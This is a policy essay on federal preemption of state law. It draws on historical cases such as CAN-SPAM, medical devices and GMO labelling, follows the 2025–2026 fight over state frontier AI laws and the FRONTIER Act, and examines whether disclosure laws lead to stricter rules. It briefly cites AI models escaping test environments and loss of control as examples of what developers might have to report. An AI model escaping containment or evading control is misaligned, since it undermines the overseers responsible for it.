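States have kept more power over deceptive email than *Gordon* might suggest. A California appeals court ruled in 2011 that people could sue over misleading emails without proving every element of fraud. In 2025 the Washington Supreme Court ruled that the state's law covers any false statement in a subject line, including a false claim that a sale is about to end. But no state can require consent before the first email, which was the central rule of SB 186.

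Congress told the FTC to plan a national Do-Not-E-Mail registry within six months and to report within two years on whether the federal spam law needed changing. The agency advised against the registry in 2004, partly because spammers could use it as a list of working addresses. In its later report, the agency judged the law broadly effective but asked for more power to pursue spammers abroad. Congress granted that power in 2006 but never restored the consent rule or the private suits. A duty to report leads to stronger rules only if the agency writing the reports wants them, as the FTC did when it used its reports on cigarettes to demand a stricter law.

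The weak law may also have lasted because email filters now keep most spam out of sight. CAN-SPAM leaves providers free to block messages. The worst spammers hide their identities and would have ignored SB 186 too. The federal ceiling mattered most for email advertisements from real companies, which the European Union and Canada allow only with some form of consent.

Spam was an unusually good case for a national rule. Congress found that an email address does not show where its owner lives, so a sender could not easily tell which state's law applied. An AI developer usually knows where its customers are, although training or testing a model differently for each state may still be impractical.

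### Medical devices

Before 1976, the federal government approved new drugs but left new medical devices largely to the states. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008) describes how that changed. About 2.2 million American women used the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, in the early 1970s, and investigators linked it to serious infections and several deaths. California had required state approval of new devices since 1970, and by 1976 states had thirteen statutes on medical devices.

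Congress responded with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which sort devices by risk. A new high-risk device, such as a heart valve, generally needs FDA approval before anyone can sell it. The manufacturer submits its studies, design, manufacturing methods and proposed label. The FDA spends an average of 1,200 hours on each application and approves the device only if it finds a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. After approval, the manufacturer needs the FDA's permission for any change that affects safety or effectiveness. This system is much closer to the imagined Testing Act than to SB 53.

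It has a large exception. A device that is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market can go through a lighter review. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices that way and gave full approval to only 32, about 1 percent of the total.

The preemption clause forbids any state requirement on a medical device's safety or effectiveness that is "different from, or in addition to" a federal one. States may ask the FDA for an exemption, and a House committee cited California's rules as an example of rules that deserved one. But the FDA refused to exempt several general provisions of California's law. The right to request an exemption is of little use to a state if the federal agency does not want to grant it.

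Justices on both sides of *Riegel* agreed that Congress wrote the clause because of state approval systems. Justice John Paul Stevens found no evidence that Congress had been worried about lawsuits by injured patients. Trade groups for drug and device companies and the George W. Bush administration later argued that the clause should block such suits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*.

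The Supreme Court first considered the question in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), which concerned a pacemaker that had gone through the lighter review. The Court let the patient's claims go ahead because the FDA had checked only whether the pacemaker resembled an older one, and so had not imposed any specific safety requirement that the lawsuit could contradict.

Charles Riegel's case involved a fully approved device. In 1996 his doctor inflated a balloon catheter in his coronary artery to ten atmospheres, two more than the label allowed. It burst, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued the manufacturer, Medtronic, under New York law, arguing among other things that the design and label were defective.

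The Court ruled against them by eight votes to one. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that federal law imposed requirements on the catheter because the FDA had approved that specific device. He also reasoned that, as in *Cipollone*, the duties that juries enforce counted as state requirements, so the clause barred a claim that the approved design was negligent. Scalia added that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped, whereas the FDA weighs both. Patients can still sue a manufacturer that broke the FDA's rules.

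Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented. She pointed out that the FDA reviews new drugs at least as rigorously as devices, yet courts had overwhelmingly allowed patients to sue over approved drugs. The laws on drug approval contained no preemption clause, because no state had set up its own approval system for drugs. On her account, California's early action led Congress to write a clause that eventually deprived patients in every state of a right that users of prescription drugs kept.

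Stevens voted with the majority but wrote that nobody had fully appreciated the clause's significance until many years after Congress passed it. The Court decided *Riegel* 32 years after the statute passed. People could also take years to fully appreciate the significance of an AI law that bars state "requirements" and does not mention lawsuits.

Patients lost most of the cases that followed. The Congressional Research Service cites a study of 75 lower court rulings on fully approved devices, in which judges found preemption 77.3 percent of the time. The figure includes cases that judges dismissed because patients had given too little detail about which federal rule the manufacturer broke. Patients often cannot identify the rule until a lawsuit gives them access to the company's records.

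Opponents of preemption also argue that lawsuits uncover dangers that manufacturers did not disclose to the FDA. If so, the ruling removed a source of information as well as compensation. Supporters answer that fear of lawsuits can delay devices that would save lives.

In March 2009 two senior House Democrats, Frank Pallone and Henry Waxman, introduced a bill to reverse *Riegel*, as Crowell's *In Wake of Wyeth Pharma Decision, Congressional Democrats Introduce Bills* (2009) reports. The bill failed even though Waxman chaired the committee responsible for it and Democrats held both houses of Congress and the presidency. Rosa DeLauro's office announced another attempt ten years later in *DeLauro, Schakowsky, Fitzpatrick Reintroduce Medical Device Safety Act* (2019). That bill had four cosponsors and never left committee, according to ProPublica's *H.R.2669* (2019).

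Congress was more willing to strengthen the federal rules themselves. In 1990 it required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries involving devices, and gave the FDA new powers to order recalls and impose fines. In 2022 it added cybersecurity requirements for devices that connect to the internet. Preemption did not keep federal device law weak. But that law had always required more than disclosure, and the FDA, which administered it, already had decades of experience approving drugs when the law passed.

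### Genetically modified food

In 2014, Vermont passed Act 120, which required labels on food produced with genetic engineering starting July 1, 2016. Connecticut and Maine had already passed similar laws, but those would take effect only if enough nearby states passed them too. Food manufacturers sued Vermont, but in 2015 a federal judge refused to suspend the law. Several large companies, including General Mills and Campbell, then decided to label their products nationwide because it was easier than making separate packs for a state with about 625,000 people.

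Much of the food industry wanted Congress to override Vermont's labelling law without creating a federal duty to disclose. In July 2015 the House passed a bill that would have barred state labelling requirements and left disclosure voluntary, but a similar bill stalled in the Senate the following March. In July 2016, two weeks after Vermont's law took effect, Congress settled on a compromise that required companies to disclose genetically modified ingredients but let them use a code that shoppers scan with a phone.

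The federal law bars states from requiring labels on genetically modified food unless the requirement is identical to the federal one. It preserves other legal remedies under state and federal law. But it gives the Department of Agriculture (USDA) no power to fine companies that fail to disclose, while Vermont could have fined them up to $1,000 a day for each product.

Vermont's law was still a partial success for people who wanted labels. It pushed an industry that had asked for voluntary disclosure into accepting a national mandate. The Center for Food Safety's *Federal Court Sides with the Public's Right to Know* (2026) describes this as the first federal law to require such labelling. It covered far more people than Vermont's law, but it was milder and barred states from requiring more.

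States lost their power to require labels as soon as President Barack Obama signed the bill on July 29, 2016, but USDA did not issue its rules until December 2018, and companies did not have to follow them until January 2022. For more than five years, neither the states nor the federal government required a label. Congress would create the same kind of gap if it barred state AI laws before federal AI duties took effect.

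USDA's rules were also narrower than many supporters had expected. They exempted highly refined foods, such as some cooking oils, if they contained no detectable modified genetic material. The Center for Food Safety, which represented opponents of the rules in court, says these foods account for about 70 percent of genetically modified ingredients.

The scannable codes were a second problem. Congress had told USDA to study whether shoppers could use them, and to provide "additional and comparable" options if they could not. Mondaq's *Federal Court Sets January 2028 Deadline For Changes To Key Elements* (2026) recounts that a 2017 Deloitte study led USDA to conclude that the codes would not give shoppers sufficient access to the information. USDA then let companies offer it by text message, but still allowed them to use the codes alone.

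Natural food shops and consumer groups sued in 2020. Two years later, a district court upheld most of the rules. It found the text message option unlawful but left it in force while USDA worked on a replacement. On October 31, 2025, as FDLI's *Natural Grocers v. Rollins* explains, the Ninth Circuit held that USDA could not exempt a food simply because the modified material was undetectable. It also held that the district court should have struck down the provisions on codes and text messages. It let USDA keep the official term "bioengineered", which the plaintiffs had also challenged.

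On August 3, 2026, the district court ordered the unlawful provisions to end on January 1, 2028, a year earlier than USDA wanted for the codes and text messages. Companies may follow the old rules until then. Although the plaintiffs won, the new rules may not be stricter. According to Mondaq, there is a strong possibility that USDA will keep its test for undetectable material on a different legal basis. USDA also plans a new study of the codes, which might find that shoppers can now use them.

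Congress has not strengthened the food law since 2016. The only tightening has come from courts, which could act because Congress had written specific duties into the statute, including a study whose findings could require further action. A federal AI law that let developers write their own safety commitments would give judges much less to enforce.

### Temporary bars that became permanent

The 1965 cigarette law temporarily barred requirements for health warnings in advertisements, and the industry returned to Congress because the bar was due to expire. Two later temporary bars, on state credit reporting rules and internet taxes, also became permanent.

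The Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates credit bureaus, which collect people's borrowing records, and the lenders that use those records. In 1996 Congress amended it to bar states from setting their own rules on several subjects, including how quickly credit bureaus must investigate disputes and what information a bank may share with its affiliates. The ban was broadly worded ("no requirement or prohibition may be imposed under the laws of any State"), but Congress exempted a few existing state laws.

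The bar was due to loosen on January 1, 2004, but this would not have automatically revived existing state laws. A state would have had to pass a new law after that date, giving consumers more protection than the federal Act and stating that it was meant to supplement the Act. Anyone relying on a sunset clause in an AI law should therefore check whether it revives old state laws or only permits new ones.

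As the date approached, lenders and credit bureaus warned that fifty sets of rules would make credit more expensive and harder to get. California passed a strong financial privacy law in August 2003, which gave them a concrete example. On December 4, twelve days before he signed CAN-SPAM, President Bush signed a law that made the bar permanent. A federal appeals court later ruled that the Act preempted much of California's requirements for sharing information between affiliates.

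In return, the 2003 law gave everyone a free credit report each year, which several states already required, and let victims of identity theft place fraud alerts on their files. It overrode state law only on listed subjects, so states could still act on others. Starting with California, they gave people the right to freeze their credit files so that thieves could not open accounts in their names. In 2018, after hackers stole the records of more than 140 million people from the credit bureau Equifax, Congress made these freezes free nationwide and barred states from regulating them further. Credit reporting law has therefore become stronger several times, while the list of subjects that states cannot regulate has grown.

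The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred new state and local taxes on internet access, and taxes that discriminated against online commerce. It did not exempt online shopping from ordinary sales tax, and states that already taxed internet access could continue. The bar was to last three years while a commission worked out a lasting policy, but the commission did not reach the two-thirds majority it needed to make formal recommendations.

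Congress extended the bar in 2001, let it lapse in November 2003, and restored it a year later, backdating it to cover the gap. In 2007 it extended the bar for seven years, and after several shorter extensions it made the bar permanent in February 2016. The states that the original bar had allowed to keep their existing taxes lost them in 2020.

The states received much less in exchange than consumers had in the credit bargain. One likely reason is that internet users would have experienced the end of the bar as a new tax, so few members of Congress wanted to be responsible for letting it lapse. Voters would see no such charge if a bar on state AI laws ended. But companies would by then have planned around a single set of rules, and they could present the bar's expiry as a sudden new burden.

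The credit and internet tax bars also differed in what the federal government was already doing. Credit bureaus had been subject to federal duties since 1970, and the argument in 2003 was over which to add. With internet taxes, the bar was the whole policy. A three-year bar on state AI laws would be closer to the credit case if Congress passed substantial federal duties along with it, and closer to the tax case if Congress passed the bar alone and promised the duties for later.

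A 2016 federal chemicals law generally bars states from imposing new restrictions on a high-priority chemical while the Environmental Protection Agency evaluates its risks, but the bar ends if the agency misses its deadline. Companies that want to keep states out therefore have a reason to want the evaluation finished on time. The three-year bar proposed for AI would not give companies a similar reason to want timely federal action if it lasted its full term whatever the federal government did.

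### How the cases compare

| Federal law | State rules it displaced | Who wanted preemption | What states or residents kept | Did Congress strengthen federal protection later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAN-SPAM Act, 2003 | California's consent rule and private suits; spam laws in other states | Email marketers and other businesses | Rules against deceptive email; general laws on fraud and trespass | Slightly, with powers against foreign spammers in 2006 |
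| Medical Device Amendments, 1976 | State approval systems, and later many injury suits | Congress wanted to control state approval; manufacturers later sought protection from suits | Suits over breaches of FDA rules, and many suits over devices that had only the lighter review | Yes, including in 1990 and 2022 |
| Bioengineered food disclosure law, 2016 | Vermont's labels | Food manufacturers | Requirements identical to the federal one; other legal remedies | No, but courts struck down exemptions |
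| Fair Credit Reporting Act amendments, 1996 | State rules on listed subjects | Lenders and credit bureaus | Some existing laws, and subjects outside the list | Yes, in 2003 and 2018 |
| Internet Tax Freedom Act, 1998 | Taxes on internet access and discriminatory taxes on online commerce | Internet companies and opponents of new taxes | Ordinary sales taxes; older access taxes until 2020 | Not applicable, because the law's purpose was to prevent taxes |

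Of the four laws that protect consumers or patients, Congress substantially strengthened two, made a small addition to one and left one alone. Federal protection was therefore more likely to grow than the simplest version of the ceiling argument implies. But Congress did not later lift the main bar on state action in any of the five cases, even when the bar originally had an expiry date or a powerful committee chairman wanted to narrow it.

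These cases were chosen because Congress preempted state law in each one, so they cannot show how often a modest state law leads to preemption. A fair sample would also include fields where Congress left states free to go further than federal law, as with medical privacy, preemptive laws that include a schedule for tightening, as with appliance efficiency, and state laws that Congress never overrode. In 2002, for example, California became the first state to make companies tell people when hackers had stolen their personal data. By 2018 every state had such a law. Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed a national standard, but none has passed.

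## The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws

Congress has not overridden state AI laws, although supporters of preemption have been trying since 2025. Their first big attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in that year's budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on July 1, as Broadband Breakfast recounts. Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the first state frontier AI law, almost three months later, so the push for preemption cannot have started as a response to frontier laws.

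The moratorium was an example of null preemption because it offered no federal rules to replace the state ones. The vote showed little support for that approach, but the 99 senators who opposed the moratorium would not necessarily reject every kind of preemption. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) reports that by November 2025 House Republican leaders were considering another attempt through the annual defense bill. President Trump declared the same month that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard".

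| Date | Measure | Effect on state AI laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium | Would have blocked them, with no federal rules in return | Removed from the budget bill |
| December 11, 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Sets up lawsuits against them and withholds some federal money | No court ruling reported on the resulting suits |
| March 20, 2026 | White House legislative framework | Asks Congress to end state regulation of AI development | Not enacted |
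| June 4, 2026 | Great American AI Act | Would block rules on model development for three years | Discussion draft, followed by a narrower bill |
| July 1, 2026 | FTC policy statement | Would declare some of them preempted already | Still a proposal |
| July 23, 2026 | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Would block developer duties in three fields, with no end date | No committee vote reported |
| September 29, 2026 | White House accord | None | Signed, but voluntary |
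| November 19, 2026 | Representative Trahan's outline | Would block only state rules weaker than the federal ones | Full text not released |

### Lawsuits, grants and a voluntary accord

A president cannot repeal a state law, so Executive Order 14365 relied on lawsuits and funding restrictions. It ordered the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. States whose AI laws count as "onerous" also lose access to part of the funding in a federal broadband program.

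The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, but the state replaced it with a milder one before any court ruled. The suits may have added to the pressure on Colorado, although its legislators were already trying to weaken the law. On November 29, 2026, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the Justice Department's task force would get a ruling before Congress passed a statute.

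In its March framework, the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", and from punishing developers for crimes that other people commit with their models, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The framework would leave general child-protection laws in place.

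The FTC's approach could limit state AI laws without a vote in Congress. In July the agency voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement gives only the agency's opinion, but it could restrict states if judges adopted it.

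In September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, so it displaces no state law. Companies could still cite it to argue that states don't need to require audits.

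### The three-year bar and the state lawmakers' letter

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemptive AI bill, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. He needed one because preemption requires votes from both parties, as Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts eventually agreed. She wrote that the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities, had persuaded her to act.

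Their Great American AI Act was 269 pages long, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Its three-year bar applied to any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* notes that the draft spared state laws on activities "upon or after the deployment" of a model.

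The line between regulating AI's development and regulating its use is hard to draw. Suppose a state forbids chatbots from encouraging self-harm. The rule applies after deployment, but a company might have to retrain its model to comply, and could then argue that the state was regulating development.

A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, wrote on June 16 to oppose the three-year bar. They warned that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In Congress, the conservative Texas Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

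Another objection was that the draft's federal duties depended on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that if preemption took effect first, state law would be gone before its federal replacement was ready. A similar gap in food labelling lasted more than five years.

### What the FRONTIER Act would close to states

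In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its federal duties go well beyond those in SB 53. Large developers would have to hire an outside auditor every year. The largest would also have to let a licensed independent verification organization judge whether their safeguards are adequate, meaning that they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Developers would have to report stolen model weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

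Section 9(b) is the preemption clause. It bars states and cities from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three fields:

- *Transparency.* What a developer must disclose about its catastrophic-risk practices, its test results, or a model's capabilities and training where these bear on catastrophic risk.
- *Outside auditing and verification.* Any assessment of those practices by someone other than the developer. This includes a rule that a developer must obtain certification or other approval before it releases a model.
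- *Incident reporting.* Reports to any government body about safety or security incidents, and about other events that bear on a model's potential for catastrophic harm.

The clause is much narrower than the June version. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office said the June draft would override a California law requiring AI companies to publish summaries of their training data. That law would probably survive the July bill, because the transparency field covers disclosures about training only where they relate to catastrophic risk. Trahan's office says the narrowing resolved the main concern of Public Knowledge, a consumer group that now backs the bill.

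Under four savings clauses, states could still protect children, set rules for their own governments' use of AI, and apply general laws that do not target AI developers. They could also regulate businesses and people who use AI, unless the rule puts a substantive duty on developers over how they build, test or release models.

None of the three fields covers whistleblowers, so SB 53's whistleblower provisions would probably stand. They matter because the federal bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation, which ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes.

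The preempted fields also leave out direct safety standards. The Testing Act imagined earlier would be preempted because it makes a laboratory's approval a condition of release. But a state law banning the release of any model able to give expert help with biological weapons involves no disclosure, audit or incident report, so California could still pass it under the wording of section 9(b). A developer would have to argue implied preemption, perhaps on the ground that Congress wanted regulators to weigh a model's benefits against its risks and a flat ban ignores the benefits.

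In other respects the July bar is wider than it looks:

- *It has no end date.* At the December panel Fiefia attacked a three-year ban, but that limit comes from the June draft.
- *It shields companies that the federal duties do not reach.* The duties begin at 10^26 operations, while section 9 protects any company that builds, trains or owns an AI model. If a developer trained a biology model with half that much computing, federal law would not make it disclose its safety tests and no state could do so either.
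- *That gap could only grow.* The new federal AI security office may raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even though better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less computing.
- *A second preemption clause sits elsewhere in the bill.* Licensed verification organizations would be immune from state lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. Only a federal claim for willful misconduct that led to death or serious injury would remain.

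The bill doesn't solve the timing problem. Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish their safety frameworks and arrange their first audits, but section 9 contains no delay. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute praised the bill but asked that state laws stay in force until the federal replacements are ready.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, raises a different danger. The preemption clause does not depend on the federal duties staying in force. If a court struck down the disclosure rules, for example on free speech grounds, the bar on state laws could remain permanently without them. The commentary says one added sentence would fix this.

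### Trahan's floor and the November election

On November 19, Trahan released an outline that would change section 9(b) to floor preemption, so that state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting. It would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

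Congressman Jay Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him. In July, his office's announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, had promised "a uniform national standard" that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. A federal floor that states could exceed would not deliver that, and companies would lose most of their reason to support the bill.

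Between the July bill and Trahan's outline, Democrats won both houses of Congress. According to Lau and colleagues, they will have at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. From January, Democrats will choose which bills reach a vote, so a ceiling can no longer pass on Republican votes alone. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, is one of the new House members. He wants federal safety standards with independent verification and fines, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

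Even after the election, Democrats need Republican votes to enact a floor. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join the Democrats. Trump could also veto a bill that left strict state laws in place, since his executive order was meant to get rid of them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which would require about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans if every Democrat voted in favor.

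If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act in the last weeks of the session, the bill will expire and have to be reintroduced in January. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced and lists no later action as of September. It had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November.

### An audit, a deadline and a shutdown order

Three state rules show how much depends on the wording. The first, already in Illinois law, requires an annual outside audit. The second is a hypothetical three-day deadline for reporting safety incidents, which a state adopts after the federal law passes with a 15-day deadline, the same as SB 53's. The third would let a state attorney general take a dangerous model off the market for 30 days. California's government has also proposed a shutdown power.

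| State rule | H.R. 9925 as introduced | Trahan's floor |
|---|---|---|
| Existing annual audit | Probably barred | Survives where it protects people more than the federal audit |
| Later three-day deadline | Barred | Probably survives |
| Shutdown order | Unclear | More likely to survive, but open to challenge |

Whether Illinois keeps its audit requirement under the July text depends on the word "new", which the bill does not define. If "new" means adopted after the federal law, Illinois keeps the requirement. If it means additional to federal duties, Illinois keeps only the part that matches the federal audit. If it means any duty that a state creates, Illinois loses the whole requirement.

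The sponsors clearly did not intend the first reading. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is "aimed at" state laws such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. Section 9(b) also forbids states to "enforce" such requirements, which suggests that it covers existing laws. But some judges give little weight to what sponsors say about a bill, and they might rule based on the word Congress chose.

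If the federal law were a floor, Illinois would have to show that its audit protects people more than the federal one. This would be easy to show for developers too small for the federal audit, but harder for the largest companies, because the federal bill also gives them a licensed verifier.

A three-day deadline is later than the federal law, stricter than it, and created by the state, so the July text bars it on any reading of "new".

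Whether a federal floor would preserve the state's three-day deadline could depend on how a judge compares the two laws. Three days is stricter than the federal 15, but if the state had copied SB 53's narrow definition of an incident, which leaves out thefts of model weights that injure nobody, its law would be weaker than the federal one on coverage. A judge who compared the laws provision by provision would keep the deadline, while one who compared them as a whole might decide that the state law was weaker.

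Section 9 does not list shutdown orders among its fields. Section 8 makes the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders the only way to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but that limit applies only to federal officials, including the President. A judge who considered only these provisions would uphold the state's power to order a shutdown.

Another judge could rule that the order falls within the auditing field. That field covers evaluations "by a person other than its developer", and a state would presumably evaluate a model before ordering it off the market. Courts usually presume that "person" in a federal statute does not include a state. However, the bill's transparency field refers to disclosure to "any State, member of the public, or other person", which implies that the bill counts a state as a person.

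Developers could also argue implied preemption. Federal emergency orders come with hearings, time limits and review by a single court in Washington, so Congress may have wanted one official to make these decisions. The argument would be strongest if the Secretary had just examined the same model and lifted a federal order against it.

Floor preemption would weaken that argument by showing that Congress was willing to let states go further, but might not defeat it. In *Geier*, the Supreme Court found implied preemption despite a clause that preserved state lawsuits. Trahan could settle the question by naming shutdown powers in her text.

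### Did the state laws bring on the demand for a ceiling?

The frontier laws clearly influenced the later federal bills. Trahan's office named them as the target of section 9, and the June draft appeared shortly after the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, timing that IAPP's *A view from DC* calls "probably not a coincidence". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state proposals had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law, and suggested that these could be a blueprint for a preemptive federal law. Critics of modest laws predicted that they would become a ceiling in this way.

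But Congress might have considered a federal frontier bill in 2026 even if California had done nothing. The moratorium shows that many Republicans wanted to limit state regulation before any frontier laws existed, and Trahan cites Mythos as her reason for joining the effort.

The state laws may have had more effect on what supporters of preemption had to offer in return. In 2025 they offered no federal duties, but a year later the leading House bill included audits, licensed verifiers and federal shutdown orders. Vermont's labelling law had a similar effect on the federal food bill. But more capable models and rising public concern could have produced much of the change in the AI proposals. An exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring found that 56 percent of voters considered AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

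States have kept legislating. Illinois passed its frontier law after the executive order, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 despite CCIA's request for a veto. Federal opposition can still stop a state bill without preemption. Utah's HB 286, for example, died after the White House objected.

December 2026 is seventeen months after the Senate's vote on the moratorium, a short time for Congress. For now, no federal statute limits how strict state rules on frontier AI can be, and one of the two people who wrote the leading bill no longer wants it to include such a limit.

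## Whether disclosure rules produce the evidence for stricter rules

No federal law stops California from strengthening SB 53, so what the state learns from the law matters. The Carnegie group expects the law to produce evidence for later policy. So does the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank that likes SB 53 because it is narrow. Its *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes the framework and reporting duties as a way to get policymakers the information they need to refine their laws.

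Disclosure leads to stricter rules through a chain of four steps:

1. Companies disclose facts that outsiders can compare, such as how often each developer's models escaped a test environment.
2. Someone analyses them. A reporter might rank the developers, for example.
3. The result embarrasses a company or the whole industry.
4. A legislator or regulator uses it to get a stricter rule.

Three older disclosure laws, on toxic chemicals, mortgages and trans fat, show how often the chain holds.

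### Toxic chemicals

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later Congress required American factories to report each year how many pounds of each listed chemical they released, but it set no limit on the releases. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the reports as the Toxics Release Inventory, and the first full set came out in June 1989.

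Every factory reported its pollution in pounds, so anyone could rank them. The National Wildlife Federation, an environmental group, soon published a list of the 500 largest polluters.

In *Pollution as News* (1995), the economist James Hamilton tested whether the EPA's pollution figures were news to journalists and investors. The more pollution a company had released, the more likely newspapers were to write about it. On the day the EPA published the data, the 436 companies whose share prices he studied lost an average of $4.1 million in value, relative to what the movement of the whole market would have predicted. That is little for a large company, but it suggests that investors had learned something. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the 40 companies whose share prices fell most later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries did.

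Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999, but actual releases may have fallen by less, because factories can estimate their releases instead of measuring them. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from EPA air monitors and found that the readings did not always show the large drops that factories reported. Other pollution laws also took effect in those years, so disclosure may not explain all of the real decline.

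The inventory's influence on Congress is clearer. In the twenty years before 1990, the EPA had set emission standards for only seven hazardous air pollutants. The first reports showed that factories had released about 2.7 billion pounds of toxic chemicals into the air in 1987, and supporters of a stricter law used the total to argue that the old approach had failed. In 1990 Congress listed 189 pollutants and ordered the EPA to set standards for the industries that emitted them.

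All four steps happened here within about four years, but the data may have mattered less than the sequence suggests. Representative Henry Waxman, who publicized early figures in March 1989, had wanted a stricter law since Bhopal. President George H. W. Bush announced his own clean air plan a week before the EPA published the full inventory.

### Mortgage lending

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 made lenders report how much they lent in each neighborhood. Congress wanted to know whether banks were refusing to lend in Black and poor areas. In 1977 Congress went further and told bank regulators to assess whether banks served their whole communities. But Senator William Proxmire sponsored both laws, so the second may have passed more because of his persistence than because of the data.

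In 1988 the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* used the disclosures to show that local lenders made five times as many loans in white neighborhoods as in Black neighborhoods with similar incomes. The next year Congress required lenders to report the race, sex and income of each applicant and whether the application succeeded. The first of these figures, released in 1991, showed that lenders had rejected Black applicants more than twice as often as white ones.

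Lenders replied that the data left out the reasons for their decisions, such as applicants' debts and credit histories. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston therefore asked local lenders for 38 more facts about each application. Its study covered about 3,000 applications from 1990. Lenders had rejected 28 percent of Black and Hispanic applicants and 10 percent of white applicants, a gap of 18 percentage points. In *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, Munnell, Tootell and colleagues (1996) found that differences in credit history, debt, income and other characteristics explained more than half of this gap, leaving about 8 points.

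Critics attacked the study for years. Day and Liebowitz (1998), in *Mortgage Lending to Minorities*, argued that errors in the data had produced much of the remaining gap. The economist Gary Becker argued that if banks held minority applicants to a higher standard, the minority borrowers they accepted should default less often, and there was no evidence that they did. But default rates describe all the borrowers a bank accepts, while discrimination mostly affects applicants near the cutoff. Ross and Yinger (2002) reanalysed the Boston data in *The Color of Credit* and concluded that the critics' objections did not account for the gap.

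Lending discrimination had been illegal since 1968, so the findings mainly helped officials enforce existing law. In 1992 the Justice Department settled its first major lending discrimination case, against Decatur Federal, an Atlanta lender. The mortgage data led to more disclosure and enforcement, but was only loosely connected to new prohibitions.

The case also shows that a first round of disclosure can settle little. The figures raised a suspicion but could not confirm it, and an institution with access to the lenders' files had to investigate further.

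### Trans fat

In 2003 the FDA ordered food companies to state on the label how much trans fat each serving contained, starting in 2006. Many companies changed their recipes instead of printing a high number. The FDA estimated that average intake fell from 4.6 grams a day in 2003 to about 1 gram in 2012. In 2015 it ruled that partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fat, were no longer "generally recognized as safe", and gave companies three years to stop using them.

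A disclosure rule for trans fat came before a near-ban, but the label did not supply the evidence for the ban. Medical researchers had linked trans fat to heart disease in the early 1990s, and that research was the reason for the label. The label made a ban less expensive for companies by encouraging them to find substitutes earlier. By 2015 most had done so, and fewer had reason to fight. New York City's 2006 restrictions on restaurants had also pushed the industry to look for substitutes.

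SB 53 could help in the same way without producing any striking data. If developers responded to the duty to describe their safeguards by building more secure test environments, a law requiring such environments would cost them less.

### When anyone uses what companies disclose

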